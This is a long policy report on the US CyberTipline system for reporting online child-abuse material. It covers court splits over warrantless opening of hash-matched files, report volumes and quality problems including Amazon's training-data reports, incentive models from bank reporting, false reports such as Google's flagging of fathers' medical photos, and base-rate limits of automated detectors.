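Even when a company has searched independently, the police may need a warrant to look at what it found. Under the private-search doctrine, they can repeat a private search without a warrant but cannot go significantly beyond it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company found white powder in a damaged package, and the Supreme Court held that a federal agent could inspect the package without a warrant. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), people who received a misdirected package read the labels on some films but did not watch them. The Court held that government agents needed a warrant to watch the films.

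After a hash match, the company knows that the file is identical to one a person has already viewed, but nobody has opened the copy in the user's account. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported after a hash match. Other courts are divided on the question.

| Date | Court | Case | Did police need a warrant to open a hash-matched file? |
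|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* | No |
| 2020 | Sixth Circuit | *Miller* | No |
| 2021 | Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* | Yes |
| 2024 | Second Circuit | *Maher* | Yes |
| January 2026 | Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* | No |
| March 2026 | Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* | Yes |
| July 2026 | Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* | No |

A federal appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region, so a federal case in Florida can rely on a warrantless inspection that would be unlawful in Virginia.

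The courts that require a warrant compare a digital file to a sealed envelope. They point out that constitutional rights are personal, so a user should not have less privacy because a company employee once viewed someone else's copy of the file. The police also learn more by opening the file than they did from the match. A company may have classified an image as showing an adolescent in a sexual act, but an officer who opens it can describe the victim and exactly what is happening.

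The Eleventh Circuit rejects all three arguments. It describes a hash as a transformation of the file's own data, unlike a label stuck on the outside. It holds that a private search need not be as thorough as the later police search if it covered the same file. In response to the argument that the right is personal, it reasons that the match connects the earlier viewing to the suspect by showing that the same image is now in the suspect's account.

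The court probably goes too far when it equates a hash with the file's content, since it describes hashing as irreversible and nobody could recover a picture from the hash. Its better argument is that a Google employee had seen an identical picture. An accurate match leaves the police little to learn, which matters if a search means learning something important. Better hashing technology would not resolve the disagreement with those who define a search as opening a closed container, because the accuracy of the match is irrelevant under that definition.

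Some of the disagreement concerns the evidence. Witnesses in Brillhart's case testified that hash matching was accurate, and nobody contradicted them, whereas the Fourth Circuit found no such evidence in the record in *Lowers*. The Eleventh Circuit left open whether a private search must involve a person at some stage. That question would matter if a company reported a new image only because a program had classified it as abusive, since no person would have viewed the image before.

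The government has another argument that does not depend on hashes. Companies' terms of service often allow them to inspect files and report crimes, so customers who accept the terms might lose their right to object when the police look at their files. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Lowers*, while the Seventh Circuit accepted a version of it in a Dropbox case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court then held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location data from Google. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Dropbox customer's lawyers, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), argue that *Chatrie* undermines the Seventh Circuit's decision.

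The U.S. Supreme Court could settle either issue. The lawyers filed the Dropbox petition in October 2026. The defendant in the Wisconsin case had already asked the Court to review the ruling on hash matches, and the Court's docket listed his petition for discussion on 28 September (*Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026).

### How the rulings affect companies and police

A prosecution can continue even if the police open a file unlawfully. In *Lowers*, a detective opened several files without a warrant. When the police followed up months later, the suspect confessed and led them to incriminating evidence. The court found the original search unlawful but allowed the later evidence, and the conviction stood. In the Wisconsin case, Justice Crawford thought the police should have obtained a warrant but agreed that the evidence should not be excluded, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In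 eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

The prosecution of Braun came closer to failing. Nobody at Microsoft, Google or NCMEC had opened the images when the Wisconsin agent looked at them without a warrant. The trial court excluded the evidence from the later search of Braun's house. The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in August 2026 because the agent's warrant application was strong enough without his descriptions of the images. The companies had a record of reliable reports, one file had a suggestive name, and a 2015 police report recorded that Braun's son had seen him chatting online with very young girls.

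In that case, the government conceded that a CyberTipline report alone does not justify searching the house linked to an IP address, so investigators need to do some work of their own first. Lexipol, which trains police officers, advises them that a hash match may help them get a warrant to open the reported file but does not replace one.

Getting the extra warrant takes time, and until it is granted, an officer with fifty unopened files cannot look through them to see which child may still be in danger. NCMEC's labels help when it already knows the image, but officers learn little from them about a file that neither the company nor NCMEC has viewed.

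Companies can largely avoid the problem by having an employee view every file before reporting it, as Yahoo did in Brillhart's case. In a Wisconsin case, a Google employee had viewed the files, and the state supreme court allowed the police to repeat the search, according to FindLaw. But companies submitted 61.8 million files in 2025, and viewing them all would require many employees to spend their days looking at child abuse.

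The government cannot safely order companies to open every file so that the police don't need warrants. If NCMEC told a company to do this, defendants could argue that the company's employees were searching on the government's behalf. NCMEC and the police therefore avoid telling companies what to search for, which detection tools to use or how to investigate before they report. Companies can choose whether to use NCMEC's hash list. NCMEC's guidelines on trafficking and enticement can describe warning signs but cannot require companies to look for them.

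The police and NCMEC know from experience what a useful report contains, but they must be careful how they ask for it. They can ask Congress to change what reports must contain, since requiring a company to include information it already holds is different from requiring it to search for more. Congress has so far left most of the contents optional.

### Removals, arrests and rescues

The CyberTipline's effect on the spread of images is easier to measure than its effect on crime. In 2025, NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about sexual or exploitative material involving children, and platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove it. NCMEC keeps sending notices until the platform has dealt with the material. Each removal helps a victim whose pictures circulate for years, although someone can still upload another copy.

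NCMEC's annual report does not give the number of arrests or rescues that resulted from CyberTipline reports. The closest figures are counts of serious cases, such as the more than 800 enticement reports in 2025 that concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Investigators have also identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material since 2023, but those children have not necessarily been removed from danger.

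An arrest rate based on all 21.3 million reports would be misleading. Four reports led to Braun, so even a successful prosecution would count as only one arrest for four reports. Many other reports concern the same widely shared image or go to countries whose police may never tell NCMEC what happened. A more useful measure would be how often American police identify a suspect or a child after receiving a referral, and how often they had no earlier lead.

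In individual cases, a report has led to suspected crimes well beyond the reported image. The files that led the police to Braun were copies of known material, and none of the reports accused him of abusing a child himself. After a search of his house and further investigation, prosecutors charged him with four counts of producing abuse material. The appeals court decided that prosecutors could use the evidence from the search, but did not consider whether he was guilty.

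## Report volume and why many reports cannot be acted on

Police officers who work on CyberTipline reports often complain of overload, which can mean several things. They may have more reports than they have time to read. A report may lack something they need, such as an internet address that would show which police force should have it. Or it may be complete but give no indication of whether it matters more than the next one. More detectives would help with the number of reports, but they still couldn't trace a user from a report that lacks identifying information.

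Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people about these problems for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study. The interviewees included police officers, NCMEC staff, company employees, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The companies that agreed to talk all make at least some effort to find abuse material, and the officers tended to be experienced, so the study may well describe the system where it works better than usual.

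### What the yearly totals count

The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. The total then fell sharply, while the number of reports with some connection to AI rose.

| Year | All reports | AI-related reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon |

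Much of the fall in 2024 comes from a change in how companies report. That year, according to NCMEC (2025), large platforms became able to bundle related reports. If ten thousand people share the same viral clip, a platform can now send one report, or a few, with details of every user, instead of ten thousand reports. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety* puts the 2024 figure at 29.2 million when each incident in a bundle is counted separately. Bundling therefore explains a little over half of the drop. NCMEC attributes the rest partly to some companies sending fewer reports and partly to end-to-end encryption, which can prevent a company from seeing what its users send.

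The small rise in 2025 is even less informative. Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, the total would have fallen again, to about 20.2 million, even though reports of enticement and trafficking rose steeply. Other companies must therefore have either sent fewer reports of abuse images or grouped them into larger bundles.

Changes in the law can also affect the totals. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to prohibit companies from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. This drop does not show that abuse in Europe fell by a similar amount. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so the 2026 total may be hard to compare with earlier ones.

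For the police, the number of reports per officer matters more than the total. In 2023, the 61 US task forces on internet crimes against children received 908,762 reports, or about 15,000 each. Grossman and colleagues found that one task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year, about eight every working day. The detective has to read each report, decide whether it describes a crime and work out which force should handle it, which can take several subpoenas. An officer in a local department received 240 a year, considered all of them actionable and felt overwhelmed.

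In the United States, an estimated 5% to 7.6% of reports lead to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images. These figures are rough. Many reports concern people who shared an image in outrage or as a joke.

Duplicate reports add to the workload. Belgium's federal police received more than 500 reports about a single offender in five months. Some platforms send a new report every time a user tries to upload a file. If the user hides their location, those reports may go to several police forces that don't know the others are involved. NCMEC links reports that share an email or IP address, but when the researchers visited in early 2024, its software recognised only exact matches. If a suspended user opened a new account with one extra digit in the username, the software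 could fail to link the two accounts.

### Reports with too little information

In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence happened. NCMEC can only make such reports available to federal agencies. An officer in the Stanford study cited a service that lets users stay anonymous and supplies only the IP address from which someone registered ten years earlier.

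NCMEC publishes the names of companies whose reports often lack a usable location. Its list for 2025 has twelve companies that each made at least 100 reports, with no usable location in more than half of those reports. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. The list also includes the dating app Grindr and the video service Zoom. In the early months of 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, whose reports began to lead to more police referrals or more notices to remove material.

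The list used to be less fair. The one for 2022 named 36 companies, 11 of which had submitted six reports or fewer, so one or two incomplete forms could put a company on it. The 100-report minimum came after the Stanford researchers suggested leaving out very small reporters. The early list still had some effect. One company had been automatically submitting files that its AI tool wrongly classified as abuse. NCMEC had complained in writing, but so kindly that the company did not realize how serious the problem was. It investigated only when it learned it would be on the list. Another company had asked NCMEC three times how to improve its reports and received no answer.

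For 2025, NCMEC counts 18.8 million referrals, which the police can act on, and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to two million more than the 21.3 million reports it received, probably because a report can concern several countries and NCMEC includes it in the total for each one.

The informational category also includes both incomplete reports and complete reports about viral images, and police in most countries do not routinely review either. NCMEC considered only 49% of reports actionable in 2022. The proportion seems to have risen to roughly four in five in 2025, but bundling, which removes viral duplicates, would have raised it even if no company had written a better report.

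### A million reports from Amazon

The largest known batch of unusable reports came from Amazon, which was trying to keep abuse images out of its AI models. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star, describes how Amazon compared the data it had gathered for training with a database of known abuse images, removed the matches and reported them to NCMEC. Nearly all the reports concerned data from outside sources.

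The reports contained almost nothing else, so NCMEC could not tell where an image had come from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. That meant it could not ask anyone to take the image down, and the police had no suspect. According to NCMEC's reply to a letter from Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, Amazon did not even include the file or its hash.

Amazon's defence, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, is that it told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. It also used a separate channel so that they would not dilute its other reports. The separate channel was sensible, since NCMEC could set the whole stream aside. But not knowing an image's source does not justify leaving out the image or the hash, and Amazon must have had both when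 it found the match.

Amazon also said that it had deliberately set a low threshold for its scanner to flag images, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". That threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data, because losing some innocent pictures does a model little harm, but it is a poor one for reporting a crime. NCMEC said it learned about the false positives only in January 2026, after more than a year of receiving the reports.

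The reports also misled the public. The CyberTipline form has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user made an abuse image with AI, a user typed a request for one, or the company found an old photograph in its training data. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports and says none involved AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending the reports and NCMEC for an ambiguous form. She notes that a press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake.

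NCMEC's later figures for 2025 suggest that Pfefferkorn was too optimistic in concluding that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material. They include more than 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed such material, 30,000 of users who tried to generate it by uploading a file with a written prompt, and 145,000 of users who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file without a written prompt. These 182,000 reports are far fewer than 1.5 million but more than twice the total number of AI-related reports in 2024.

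NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has given two different totals for 2025 reports. One version gives 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon. A later version gives "more than 400,000" and does not mention Amazon. NCMEC does not explain the change, but it almost certainly subtracted Amazon's reports. It also raised its count of reports that don't show how the user or company had used AI, from 133,000 to 200,000. With that correction, the categories add up to about 400,000.

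Other AI companies have shown that useful reports are possible. Google and OpenAI also found suspected abuse images in training data, and Meta and Anthropic search for them, although Anthropic says it has had none to report. In 2025, companies other than Amazon submitted about 12,000 reports about training data. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from these companies included enough detail to pass on to the police.

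OpenAI's reports rose even faster than Amazon's. OpenAI sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI reports users' uploads and requests as well as images, so its count could have grown because it had more users, because it got better at spotting abuse, or because more people tried to misuse its products.

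### Two reports that look the same

The Stanford study's central finding is that even when reports have nothing obviously wrong with them, officers can be unable to tell which to investigate first. Suppose two men each upload one known abuse image to the same platform, and both reports contain the same kind of file, an email address and an IP address. One investigation might find nothing more, while the other finds that the man is abusing a child.

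Grossman and colleagues cite a case in which a report about a single uploaded image led to five arrests, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. One officer told them that many of his big cases began with single-file reports rated lowest priority. Many of these reports now go uninvestigated, but a former officer remembered when there was time to look into them, which sometimes led to catching careful offenders who had slipped up once.

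People remember surprising successes better than dull failures, so these stories don't show how often an ordinary report involves ongoing abuse. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody has fully investigated enough of the reports that police set aside. But interviewees widely believed that more investigations would find more abusers.

In practice, officers ranking reports look for people they already know, such as registered sex offenders, or people in positions of trust, such as teachers. One interviewee objected that unknown people may deserve more attention because the police know nothing about the risk they pose. Where a court requires a warrant to open the file, officers must rank the report before seeing the image.

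Companies can mark a report as urgent, but officers complained that some do so too readily. Officers set aside other work for an urgent report, only to find that it concerns a teenager being blackmailed by someone in West Africa whom they are unlikely to arrest. Some officers suspected companies of trying to shift the blame in case the victim came to harm. The companies have the better argument, because NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after this kind of blackmail, and officers can still reach the child even when an arrest is unlikely.

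A company often knows more than it puts in its report. One officer kept receiving reports about accounts that seemed to have been hacked. The platform listed the dates of password changes but never said it suspected a hacker, so he felt obliged to investigate the accounts' owners. Company employees told the researchers that a wrong guess in a report could damage a prosecution. Another platform states its suspicions in its reports and repeatedly tells the police to check them, and officers find this exceptionally helpful. That seems the better practice, because a clearly marked guess helps an officer decide where to start without being mistaken for evidence.

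Some things have improved since the study. Besides bundling and the longer period for which companies must keep reported material, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes a free online guide to reporting from the Tech Coalition, an industry group whose membership costs at least $10,000 a year. NCMEC is also rebuilding its reporting system, though in January 2026 it said the project was at an early stage and would take several years. These changes should reduce duplicates and produce fuller reports, but they won't help tell apart the two men with one image each.

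Information from outside a report might help an officer decide where to start. NCMEC had already commissioned a tool that checks the IP addresses in its reports against data from file-sharing networks. If an address had also been used to trade abuse files there, an officer would have a reason to investigate it first. The Stanford researchers urged NCMEC to put the tool into use.

### Why companies send reports that nobody can use

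Meta's services sent about 86% of all company reports in 2023, and the quality of those reports became an issue in New Mexico's child safety case against the company. State officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified in March 2026 that federal reporting law was to blame for any over-reporting.

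Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, testified that Meta had hindered the police by sending an overwhelming number of images that were often unhelpful, MLex reported. In May, an executive of a child protection organisation told the New Mexico judge of "ongoing quality issues" with Meta's reports (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told*).

New Mexico won $942 million and five years of supervised changes at Meta. But the state's claims concerned deceptive statements and harmful design, and the changes listed in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) do not include improving the company's tips. The outcome therefore doesn't settle whether Sinha was right about the law.

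The law explains why there are so many reports better than it explains why some contain so little information. A company risks a fine if it knowingly fails to report an apparent offence, but it risks nothing by reporting an innocent picture. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit image of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. If a company guesses that the person is an adult and is wrong, it may have broken the law, so it reports the image. However, the law does not prevent a company from marking a picture as a likely meme or adding the time and place of an upload.

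Banks face a similar incentive. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show how higher fines for missed cases can make these reports less informative.

The model has two players, a bank and the government, and a single transaction. The bank monitors the transaction and receives a signal, high or low, that is usually right about whether the transaction is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an honest customer.

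Suppose 100 out of 1,000 transactions are money laundering, and the signal is right nine times in ten. It will be high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 honest ones. It will be low for the other 10 laundering transactions and the other 810 honest ones. A transaction with a high signal therefore has a one in two chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a one in 82 chance.

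The bank reports a transaction when

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report.

Suppose the government discovers one in 10 unreported cases and each report costs the bank $50. If a transaction has a high signal, the bank has a one in 20 risk of a fine if it doesn't report, so it reports if the fine is more than $1,000. If the signal is low, the risk is one in 820, and the bank reports only if the fine is more than $41,000.

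With a fine between those amounts, the bank sends 180 reports and half of them are correct. With a higher fine, it reports all 1,000 transactions and a tenth of the reports are correct, the same share the government would have found by picking transactions at random. The bank still knows which 180 looked suspicious, but the government can no longer tell from the reports.

Takáts proposes lower fines, though not so low that banks stop monitoring. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $450 fee would raise the cost of a report to $500, and the bank would report everything only if the fine exceeded $410,000. The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates those crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report them is more likely to be caught, and the same fine has a stronger effect.

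The evidence from banking is mixed. In the decade before 2006, American fines and reports rose while money laundering prosecutions fell, which fits the model but could have other causes. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and their quality declined in most of the countries examined, but the reverse happened in the Netherlands. The paper attributes the difference to Dutch legal institutions and culture.

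Masciandaro, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found signs that Italian bankers do over-report. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks sent more reports after an inspection, and that the additional reports were not just low-quality ones. Inspections may have done less damage to report quality than Takáts's model would suggest because an inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas the fine in the model depends only on what the bank failed to report.

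The model only partly fits the CyberTipline. Congress raised the maximum fines in 2024, yet companies reported fewer incidents that year, even after adjustment for bundling, so other factors clearly had a stronger effect. More importantly, the bank in the model can only report or stay silent, while a company reporting to NCMEC can attach the image, the conversation and a note on how serious the case looks. If companies include this information, a high fine may produce more reports without making the important ones harder to find.

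A fee per report would also be a bad idea for child protection. American companies don't have to search for abuse material, so the easiest way to avoid the fee would be to stop searching for it.

### Better forms, better feedback and more staff

The most promising remedy for reports that lack information is a rule that Congress could pass requiring companies to include certain facts if they have them, such as the file, the time of the upload and the IP address. Under such a rule, Amazon would have had to send the images or explain why it couldn't. The rule would need to let companies send urgent reports first and add missing facts later. It wouldn't help when a company never collected the information, and some services might respond by collecting less.

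Bundling has removed millions of duplicates with little apparent loss, because a bundle still identifies every user. NCMEC once received a million reports in a day because of one viral meme, and could handle them only by using software to group them. New AI-generated images would be harder to handle, since each is different and none matches a known hash. The Stanford researchers warned that a million of those would be unmanageable. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had labelled about 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, so it had not yet faced that volume.

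Labels work only if companies use them. The form has had a box for AI-generated files since October 2023, but by the end of 2025 companies had marked only about 11,000 files. Companies also underuse the box for memes. An officer may need several minutes to close a report about a meme, a serious burden when hundreds arrive. In one case, NCMEC told a platform that a meme was not abuse material, but the platform disagreed and kept reporting it. Replacing the "Generative AI" box with separate boxes for training data, uploads, requests and finished images would at least prevent another misunderstanding like the one about Amazon.

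Many companies want feedback on their reports, and giving it would take little effort. NCMEC's system lets the police record what came of a report, but they rarely do, probably because they are too busy. The Stanford researchers think that even one set of comments a year would help small companies. Constitutional limits make NCMEC wary of telling companies what to put in a report, but it can tell them when the police were unable to use one. Public criticism may also lead companies to improve their reports. Amazon's reports improved in early 2026, around the time of the Bloomberg story, although NCMEC had also been complaining to the company directly.

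More staff would help with volume, but the police need more than detectives. One officer said that ten more officers like him would not be enough without people to carry out searches, interview witnesses and examine seized devices. NCMEC loses technical staff to the companies whose reports it handles. In the 2023 financial year, it received $41.4 million from Congress, and the 61 task forces shared $40.8 million. Some interviewees felt that the two were competing for the same money. Extra money for NCMEC's software would probably help more at first, because one improvement there saves time in every police force, but taking it from the task forces would defeat the purpose.

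Some local police forces have responded to the workload by leaving the task force network. Interviewees traced this partly to a case in Washington state, where six months passed between a task force receiving a report and the arrest of a foster father who was abusing children. The authorities settled the resulting lawsuit for $10.5 million. A small department that leaves the network receives no reports and so can't be sued for neglecting them, but its share of the work goes back to the task force.

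When reports look alike, the police need to know which details predict that a suspect is abusing a child. They could fully investigate a random sample of the reports they would normally set aside and record what they found. This would take detectives away from cases that seem more urgent, but a few hundred investigations might give officers a better guide than instinct and would show how much abuse the current system misses.

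## False reports and the people they name

Complaints about bad reports often fail to distinguish false reports from reports the police cannot act on. A report the police cannot act on wastes their time, but it may be true, as when a company reports a genuine abuse image with an IP address that does not lead to a suspect. A false report can also cause an innocent person to lose an email account or be visited by detectives. For example, if a company reports a father's photograph of his son's infection as abuse and includes the father's name and phone number, the police can act on the false report immediately.

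### Machine error, local law, context and malice

Some false reports come from software errors. In 2025 Germany's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), told the hosting company Flokinet that two pages on its servers contained child abuse material and asked it to delete them urgently. According to *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026), one link led to a film of the composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet hosted neither video. Its server had only displayed YouTube videos and had been offline for six months. The BKA said its software automatically collects links from criminal platforms. Apparently nobody had opened these two. Flokinet pointed out the error within two hours. The BKA withdrew the notice four days after sending it, after a journalist had asked about it.

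Other reports concern material that is lawful where the user lives. American companies report apparent offences under American law, but most of the users are abroad. A German officer may find that a reported image breaks no German law. The company has done what American law requires, but the police have received the name of someone who committed no crime.

A report can also correctly identify an abuse image but misjudge the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer, after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. He lost access for months, although he had reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites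 a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities. Facebook judged that 75% of them had shared the material without malice, for reasons such as outrage or poor humour. Grossman and colleagues point out that sharing such an image is illegal in the United States whatever the motive, so the company still has to report it.

Deliberate false accusations are the hardest to detect. Someone who knows a former partner's password could upload a known abuse image to that person's account. The company's report would then give the correct file, account and time, and the only clue to the real culprit might be an unfamiliar IP address. Nobody knows how often this happens, and the Irish and German police figures below have no category for it. The Digital Services Act addresses malicious notices by requiring platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices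 from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. It also lets coordinators suspend trusted flaggers whose notices are inaccurate.

### The fathers whom Google reported

In February 2021, a San Francisco father named Mark noticed his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared the infection. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes what followed.

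In 2018, Google developed a program to recognise abuse images that nobody had seen before. The program flagged Mark's pictures, and a Google moderator would have looked at them before the company reported him to the CyberTipline. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the security codes for other accounts.

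The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not tell Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that arrived in December, ten months later. He sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. He considered suing, but decided it was not worth the $7,000 it would probably cost.

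A day after Mark's troubles began, Google flagged a Houston father, Cassio, who had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request. A detective called him in and cleared him after seeing his messages to the doctor, but Cassio, like Mark, did not get his account back.

Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. They had also found an earlier video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed his wife and son one morning. Google said in a statement published by Gizmodo that its specialists check flagged images, consult paediatricians and review every appeal, and that it reinstates accounts after an error.

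In December 2022 Google began to let users give more context when they appealed, though it would still remove and report the flagged images, according to Hill's *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (2022). The change did not help the fathers. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* includes a later update from the reporter that neither had recovered his account, though one got some of his data back from the police. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) describes a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She got her account back after four months, once The New York Times had raised the case with Google.

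The number of similar cases is unknown. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and people who are wrongly accused have good reason to keep quiet. Official counts can include mistaken reports. The CyberTipline's count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims reported to the authorities in 2021 included the two fathers' sons.

### What the Irish and German police counted

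The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained a breakdown of the 4,192 referrals that Irish police received from NCMEC in 2020 and published it in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022).

| Police category | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 409 | 10% |
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 2% |
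| Viral | 333 | 8% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12% |
| IP address that police could not trace further | 940 | 22% |

The 471 referrals that were not child abuse material are the clearest false reports. The police gave children playing on a beach as an example of what they do not pursue. ICCL thinks the true number is probably higher, because the police did not define "below the threshold" or say whether the 471 included 51 referrals marked "adult". The eight categories in the table add up to exactly 4,192, so the 51 are probably already counted in one of them, most likely among the 471.

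The same sum suggests that more of the referrals were abuse material than the 20% reported by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. EDRi's figure counts only the 852. If the categories don't overlap, adding the 409 actionable referrals raises the share to 30%. The police are unlikely to have pursued those if the images were innocent. Many of the viral and self-generated images were probably real abuse material as well. The 940 referrals with untraceable addresses may be true or false, but there are twice as many of them as clear errors, which suggests that in Ireland missing information was a bigger problem for the police than false accusations.

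The German figures instead measure how many tips concern a possible offence under German law. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 tips from NCMEC, of which 106,353 did, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM 2025). The remaining 48% did not. The share of criminally relevant tips had hardly changed since 2023, when it was 89,336 (Bundestag 2025) out of 180,287 (BKA chart). In June 2026 it was still only slightly more than half (Meister 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*).

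Meister calls the remaining tips false reports, but the police don't go that far. These tips include any accurate report of an image that German law permits. Ireland's 11% covers only clear errors, because Irish police had separate categories for images below the threshold and for people of uncertain age. Adding those categories brings the Irish share to 38%, much closer to the German one, so the comparison with 11% doesn't show that companies make four times as many mistakes about Germans.

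Even in Germany, a criminally relevant tip often goes no further. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that, according to BKA president Holger Münch, the agency passed about 16,000 cases from the 2024 tips to state authorities. Some cases may combine many tips about one person, and in others the police cannot find out who used the account. Münch said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect, and he expected 95% if internet providers had to keep records of IP addresses for three months. Better records would let police pursue true reports that they cannot use now. They would not help people whose lawful photographs are in the half of tips that are not criminally relevant, and would make those people easier to identify.

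### A good detector and a rare crime

Child abuse images are sadly common, but when a detector looks for something much rarer, most of its alarms can be false even if it is very accurate. In an invented example, a company's chatbot has one billion conversations, and in 100 of them the user is really planning an attack. If the company's detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 99 correct alarms and about one million false ones.

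True flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False flags: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The detector misses only one planner, yet only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. This can happen even with a good detector, because there are ten million harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

Human review would remove most of the false flags. At two minutes per flag, it would take about 33,000 hours, a year's work for about twenty people. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, the company would report 94 planners and 10,000 innocent people, more than a hundred false reports for each true one. For half the reports to be correct, the reviewers could wrongly pass on only about one in 10,600 of the innocent conversations flagged. AI companies that report violent chats to the police therefore need much stronger grounds than a flag alone.

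The arithmetic also assumes that a reviewer who reads a conversation can catch the program's mistakes. This failed in the fathers' cases because the moderator saw the same explicit picture as the program but not the nurse's request. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told The New York Times that it is hard to account for things that are invisible in a photo, such as the intentions of the person who took it. A second reviewer with the same picture would probably have made the same mistake, but the Houston detective corrected it as soon as he saw the messages to the doctor.

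Reviewers may also defer to whoever made the report. *Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) discusses the worry that platforms will accept trusted flaggers' notices without checking them, and so remove lawful posts when a flagger is wrong. The evidence is mixed. Under Germany's earlier law on online platforms, companies removed 18% of the posts that official complaint bodies reported and 14% of those that individuals reported. The complaint bodies' expertise could explain this small difference. But a 2017 study of copyright notices found that platforms removed significantly more when rightsholders used privileged channels, often without much review.

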